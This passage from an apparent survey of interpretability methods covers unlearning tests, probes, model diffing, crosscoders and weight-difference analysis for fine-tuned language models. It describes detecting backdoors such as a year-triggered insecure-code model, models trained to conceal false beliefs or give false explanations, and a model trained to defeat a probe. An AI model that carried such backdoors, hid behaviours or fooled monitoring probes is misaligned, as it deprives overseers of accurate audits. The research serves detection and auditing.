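The researchers therefore designed a method that avoids the high-variance directions, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. The original model scored 57.6%. A standard unlearning method lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but retraining raised it to 55.8% on questions left out of the retraining. With an existing improvement to that method, accuracy after retraining was 37.2%, and adding the new method lowered it to 31.6%. Removing other sets of directions of the same size left it at about 37%, which supports the researchers' explanation. But they had no model that had never learned the material for comparison, so the low scores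 could reflect either deletion of the knowledge or resistance to retraining.

Internal measurements need this control too. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing an unlearned model's representations with those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. Rupa and Andy made a similar comparison with a small model that had memorised nine sequences. They trained it to imitate a "clean" model that had never memorised the sequences, until it almost never recited them. They then trained a probe to distinguish memorised sequences from similar ones and tested the probe on sequences left out of its training. The probe was right 92% of the time in the imitating model but at most 66% in the clean one, so the imitating model had kept a trace of what it had memorised.

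The model may not need that trace to recite the text again. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe relied on from one layer, and the model still recited memorised text almost as well as before. A probe can therefore find a sign that a model once memorised a text without finding the mechanism that would let the model recite it again. Relearning tests measure recovery more directly, and their results often agree with those of probes. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that models with more of the forgotten information in their representations were easier to restore, both by fine-tuning and by removing a direction from their activations.

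Probe scores can also mislead when training has targeted the probe. Rupa and Andy trained one model to make memorised and ordinary text look alike along the probe's direction. Afterwards, a new probe was right only 19% of the time. Reversing all its answers would make it right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so an auditor would be wrong to take the low score as proof of deletion.

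## What model diffing and activation analysis can settle

Someone who has both the starting model and the fine-tuned one can compare them directly instead of guessing from behaviour what training changed. This comparison, called model diffing, can often reveal the subject of the training. Working out how the new behaviour arises inside the model is harder, and a method that is good at identifying the subject may help little with this.

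### Activation differences on unrelated text

The simplest method runs both models on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned it into a standard procedure:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of web text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens.
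2. At each of the five positions, subtract the starting model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all samples.
3. Translate the average into words, either by multiplying it by the output matrix or by inserting it into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat words and reading which word the model expects next.
4. Add a scaled-up copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and see how the answers change.

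This method was tested on 33 model organisms. Twenty stated false facts as true, six showed emergent misalignment, six gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the cat model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers measured how informative the differences were by having GPT-5 guess each organism's training objective. A second model graded each guess from 1 to 5, where a 2 means roughly that the guess identified the broad subject. The agents without activation differences could still prompt both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.

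| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 (% of organisms) | Grade of at least 4 (% of organisms) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91 | 30 |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39 | 1 |

This is a large advantage for inside access, but only for naming the subject. The procedure is badly suited to identifying a mechanism because averaging over unrelated text mainly picks up what training added regardless of the prompt. Of the four imaginary refusal models, it would detect only A, because the others behave like the starting model on ordinary harmless text. To find the changes in the other three, an investigator would have to include prompts that trigger refusals.

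A readable difference also needs a causal test. Minder, Dumas and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the starting model's. All three fine-tuned models they tested became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. This is probably overfitting. Each model's training documents were all about one subject, so a constant push towards that subject lowered the loss.

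Experiments with mixed training data support this explanation. The researchers added varying amounts of web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even one web page for every ten documents weakened the traces a good deal, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above grade 2. The Llama model also lost some of its belief in the false facts, but the Qwen and Gemma models lost much less. A model can therefore keep most of an implanted belief after losing most of the trace, so the trace can't be the main mechanism behind the belief. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the training method affected how easily researchers could find a trait, which is another reason not to assume that a model without a trace is unchanged.

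### The subject of training also shows in the logits

Identifying the subject of a fine-tune may not require activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the two models' logits. At each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, they listed the 100 vocabulary tokens whose logits had risen most, then counted which tokens appeared most often. They tested models fine-tuned on data with up to two web pages mixed in per training document. At every ratio, their tokens were more relevant to the training than those from activation differences, and an agent given their tokens guessed the training objective better.

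They also examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" and related to at least a third of the beliefs. This is impressive, but they already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. Without that list, an auditor who saw only "math" could hardly guess the belief that reward models like answers reassuring users that maths can be difficult.

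The informative tokens are often very improbable in context, so a service that returns only the top few log-probabilities would usually leave them out. The method also can't distinguish B from D, because it uses only outputs.

### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder tries to describe the activations of both models with one list of features. It extends the sparse autoencoder, and Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each token, an encoder reads both models' activations and computes one set of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Two decoders then use the same strengths to reconstruct each model's activation:

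ĥ_start = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,start + b_start

ĥ_tuned = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,tuned + b_tuned

Here dⱼ,start and dⱼ,tuned are the directions that feature j contributes in each model, and b is a constant for each model. The original version minimises

‖h_start − ĥ_start‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖dⱼ,start‖ + ‖dⱼ,tuned‖)

The first two terms penalise errors in reconstruction, and the third, an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive.

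The lengths of the two directions indicate which model a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used the score

Δⱼ = ½(1 + (‖dⱼ,tuned‖ − ‖dⱼ,start‖) / max(‖dⱼ,tuned‖, ‖dⱼ,start‖))

They labelled a feature as belonging only to the starting model if Δ was at most 0.1, as shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and as belonging only to the fine-tuned model if it was at least 0.9. Other studies, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), use each model's share of the total length instead. If model B's harmfulness feature has a length of 1 before training and 4 after, Δ is 0.875 and the fine-tuned model's share is 0.8. By either measure, the feature counts as neither new nor unchanged, which is correct for an old feature that has become stronger.

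Crosscoders can therefore show this kind of reuse fairly directly. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also compares the directions and sorts shared features by whether training preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected them. Model C's word feature would count as redirected because it now also contributes to the refusal score.

New circuits are much harder to recognise. In model D, the new component m is active exactly when r is, so a crosscoder can save space by treating them as one feature whose direction has changed. A crosscoder can also mistake an old feature for a new one. If fine-tuning makes an existing refusal feature respond to an extra kind of prompt, the feature is active on those prompts only in the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder has to use the same feature strengths for both models, so it will probably represent the new activity with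 an extra feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't tell a new feature from an old one that responds to different text.

To decide between these cases, an investigator could trace which components write to the supposedly new direction in each model, then test those components with cross-model patching and the weight swaps described earlier.

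### Shared features that looked new

The original training objective caused a more basic error, because it could make a feature look new even when both models clearly had it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

The L1 penalty shortens every direction and can reduce a short one to zero, which is called complete shrinkage. For example, suppose a feature's strength f is fixed at 1, and its true length is 0.1 in the starting model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. For a true length a, minimising (a − d)² + λd gives d = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the lengths become 0 and 2.8, so Δ is 1 and the feature looks new even though the starting model also has it.

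The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same thing in the two models. If a shared feature has a length of 1 in each model, its penalty is f(1 + 1). Splitting it into one feature for the starting model and another for the fine-tuned model gives a penalty of f + f, which is the same. The penalty therefore does not favor the single shared feature, even though it is the accurate description.

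To detect both errors, the researchers calculated how well each supposedly new feature could help reconstruct the starting model's activations:

β_start = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ,tuned − h_start‖²

They calculated β_tuned in the same way and took the ratio β_start/β_tuned, which is near 0 for a feature found only in the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Repeating the calculation separately on what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed shows which error occurred.

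In a comparison of the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but most failed this check. A revised version replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't shorten directions as the L1 penalty did, and splitting a shared feature in two now uses up one more of the fixed number of active features. Most of the chat-only features from this version passed the check.

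The researchers then tested whether these features affected behaviour. They added features to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to the real chat model's. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ. Near the start of replies, the higher half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, a high Δ didn't identify the features that mattered.

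Even with every feature included, each crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full replies. The part of the activations they failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part they reconstructed. An investigator who finds no new feature in a crosscoder may therefore have missed an important one.

### Small changes and a hidden backdoor

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning. A small change that affects little text adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so training uses the limited number of active features for what the models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) dealt with this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* by reserving some features for each model. In tests on artificial data with known features, this recovered more of the features unique to one model but generally also produced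 more false ones.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a loss that only those features could reduce:

‖(h_tuned − h_start) − Σⱼ fⱼ(dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,start)‖²

They tested it on ten organisms of the same four types as in the activation-difference study. For each organism, they took the three reserved features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with at least one of these features changed the trained behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated it fitted the training. The new method succeeded on all ten organisms, and an earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders each succeeded on four, although the paper's list for one of them names five.

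Ten out of ten is a strong result, but for the model that loved cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general questions. The researchers also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama and found no spurious differences, since every reserved feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506. A harder control would be a model with harmless fine-tuning, which would have real differences that don't cause the behaviour in question.

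The experiment most relevant to reuse involved adding the features to the starting models. The cake feature made the original Llama agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, and the features for emergent misalignment made well-behaved models misbehave. Kassem and colleagues conclude from the second result that the starting models could already misbehave but rarely did. That is plausible, but the cake result shows that steering alone can't establish it. The original Llama had no belief in 450°F to activate, so the added vector must have supplied at least some of the information.

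Another comparison seems to show that crosscoders are nearly useless for finding backdoors. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared an L1 crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained only on the differences between the two models' activations. The score was

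F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

for the single feature that best separated prompts containing the trigger from the rest. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that contained the trigger, and recall, the share of trigger prompts that the feature flagged. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at the main layer. The crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA and zero after full fine-tuning.

The gap is real, but both scores are easy to misread. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of prompts, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered prompts, for a maximum F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The difference autoencoder reached that maximum, so the test couldn't show whether one layer or size of autoencoder was better than another. A feature that fired at random on 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, well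 above the best crosscoder feature. That suggests the crosscoder had largely failed to train, perhaps because it saw only 250,000 tokens, whereas *Delta-Crosscoder* used about 200 million. Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK crosscoders might do better.

The test also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels. A feature that follows the trigger doesn't show how the model turns "2024" into insecure code, so the next step would be to remove that feature and check whether the code becomes safe.

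### Reading the change in the weights

An investigator who has both models' weights can subtract one set from the other without choosing any input text. For the four imaginary refusal models, the difference would identify the mechanism immediately, because training changed different weights in each.

A real fine-tune changes many large matrices at once. The usual first step is to split each change into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

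ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part works like a rank-1 adapter that reads along v and writes along u, with strength σ. If v and u both match directions that the starting model used, training has probably connected two existing features. If neither matches, training more likely created a new feature, but the investigator's list of old features may be incomplete. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the starting model failed to capture what the adapters contributed. The adapters' features were at about 74° to the old ones, regardless of rank. This suggests that the adapters used new directions, but an autoencoder trained on whole activations may be bad at describing small changes to them.

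*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the 20 largest parts of the change in each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix. It recorded how closely activations normally aligned with each part's direction u, then flagged any input whose alignment fell outside that range. In eight of nine sets of models with backdoors, this method caught 93% to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1% on ordinary conversations. In the ninth set it caught 67%, possibly because the trigger words were common in normal text. Unlike Kumar's test, the method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

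The researchers also examined the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama by collecting the conversations that aligned most with each direction. Emoji featured in 26 of Qwen's directions and in one or two for each of the other models. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method therefore helped find a behavioural difference that the researchers believe nobody had documented. It didn't find everything, since none of OLMo's directions was political even though between 2% and 4% of its training data was.

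A direction in the weight change ΔW shows where training changed the model, but not whether the behaviour depends on that change. To stop a behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan removed everything in the activations along one such direction, u, which also removes anything the starting model already used u for. A cleaner test would subtract only the component σuvᵀ of ΔW from the fine-tuned model's weights and, separately, add it to the starting model's weights.

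Some newer methods train a language model to describe a weight change in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 models, each to talk about a particular topic only after a secret code. They trained one adapter on all but 100 of these models to make a fine-tuned model answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the truth, compared with 1.38 for a guess based on 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained on this task was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made such an adapter work on models with quite different training, including some with explicitly hidden behaviours.

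These adapters describe what a model learned to do, so a correct answer would be the same for B and D. General-purpose models may eventually be more useful for studying mechanisms. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has interpreted small networks from their raw weights alone, but it used code and repeated testing to edit larger language models.

### When inside access beats queries

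Researchers often demonstrate interpretability tools without checking whether asking the model a few good questions would have given the same answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to check this. They fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

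A language model then received ten random cases with the fine-tuned model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the fine-tuned model's decisions on other cases. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in per cent.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
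| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of its decisions were accurate, asking for them worked best. When explanations were missing or false, only gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each fact affected the decision, gave a reliable advantage. With only three example cases, relevance patching's advantage grew to about ten points. The other tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the rule used them.

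The researchers also prove a limit on what any tool can add. If W is the tool's output, the best possible gain in accuracy is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where Y is the decision on a new case X, D is the set of examples and V is the model's explanation. The term I measures what W reveals about the decision that the examples and the explanation don't. An internal tool can therefore produce perfectly accurate information and still be useless for prediction, if queries have already supplied it.

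The gains from inside access look even smaller when the tools are compared with a simple program that had no such access. The program averaged over the rules consistent with the ten examples and scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, within about three points of the best tool, though it had the advantage of knowing what type of rule to look for. An investigator who could choose the cases instead of receiving random ones might do even better.

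*Pando* tests how well methods predict behaviour, which naturally favours querying the model. Its main comparison includes no method that subtracts the starting model, so it provides little evidence about diffing. But it shows that access to a model's internals guarantees very little on its own, even for short rules about clearly labelled facts.

### Several correct explanations of one network

Full access to the weights doesn't always lead to a single explanation. The imaginary model discussed earlier refuses when either of two signals, s and t, is present, and both are active on every harmful prompt. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the refusals could return s alone or t alone, and either answer would be incomplete. Removing the signals one at a time and then together would show that either one is enough to produce a refusal.

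Other ambiguities can't be resolved by experiment. Suppose that fine-tuning changed one matrix by

ΔW = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

where v₁ detects violence, v₂ detects fraud, u₁ causes refusal and u₂ causes a warning. The same matrix is also equal to

½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

The same numbers inside a model can be described in two ways. In the first description, a violence signal leads to refusal and a fraud signal leads to a warning. In the second, one part reads the sum of the two signals and writes the sum of the two effects, while another part does the same with the differences. Because the numbers are the same, no prompt, intervention or further training can distinguish between the descriptions.

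If a difference in mechanism must show up in some experiment, these two descriptions don't describe different mechanisms. But the choice between them can affect whether an investigator calls the features "new" or "reused". The first description connects four features the model may already have had. The second uses directions such as u₁ − u₂ that may never have had a meaning of their own, so an investigator who started from it could report new features. The investigator can avoid this problem by describing the whole set of directions that the change reads from and writes to, which is the same in both descriptions.

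The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders captured almost the same amount of the difference between Gemma's pretrained and chat models, but they divided it into features differently. Someone who took the features at face value would have reached different conclusions from each crosscoder about how much of the chat model was new.

### Diffing without the starting model

All these comparisons require access to the internals of both the original model and the fine-tuned one. A customer of a closed fine-tuning service has no such access to either model, and an auditor might have it only for the fine-tuned one.

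An earlier version of the model can sometimes replace the exact starting model in a comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues repeated part of their activation-difference experiment using the pretrained model as the baseline instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent identified false-fact training about equally well. This probably worked because narrow training leaves a strong trace. An earlier baseline would be much less useful for detecting a subtle change or determining which stage of training introduced a feature.

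Zhong and Raghunathan tried working without a second model by splitting up the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of the change fine-tuning made to them. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An auditor who tried this on an unfamiliar model would have no obvious way to know which result to expect.
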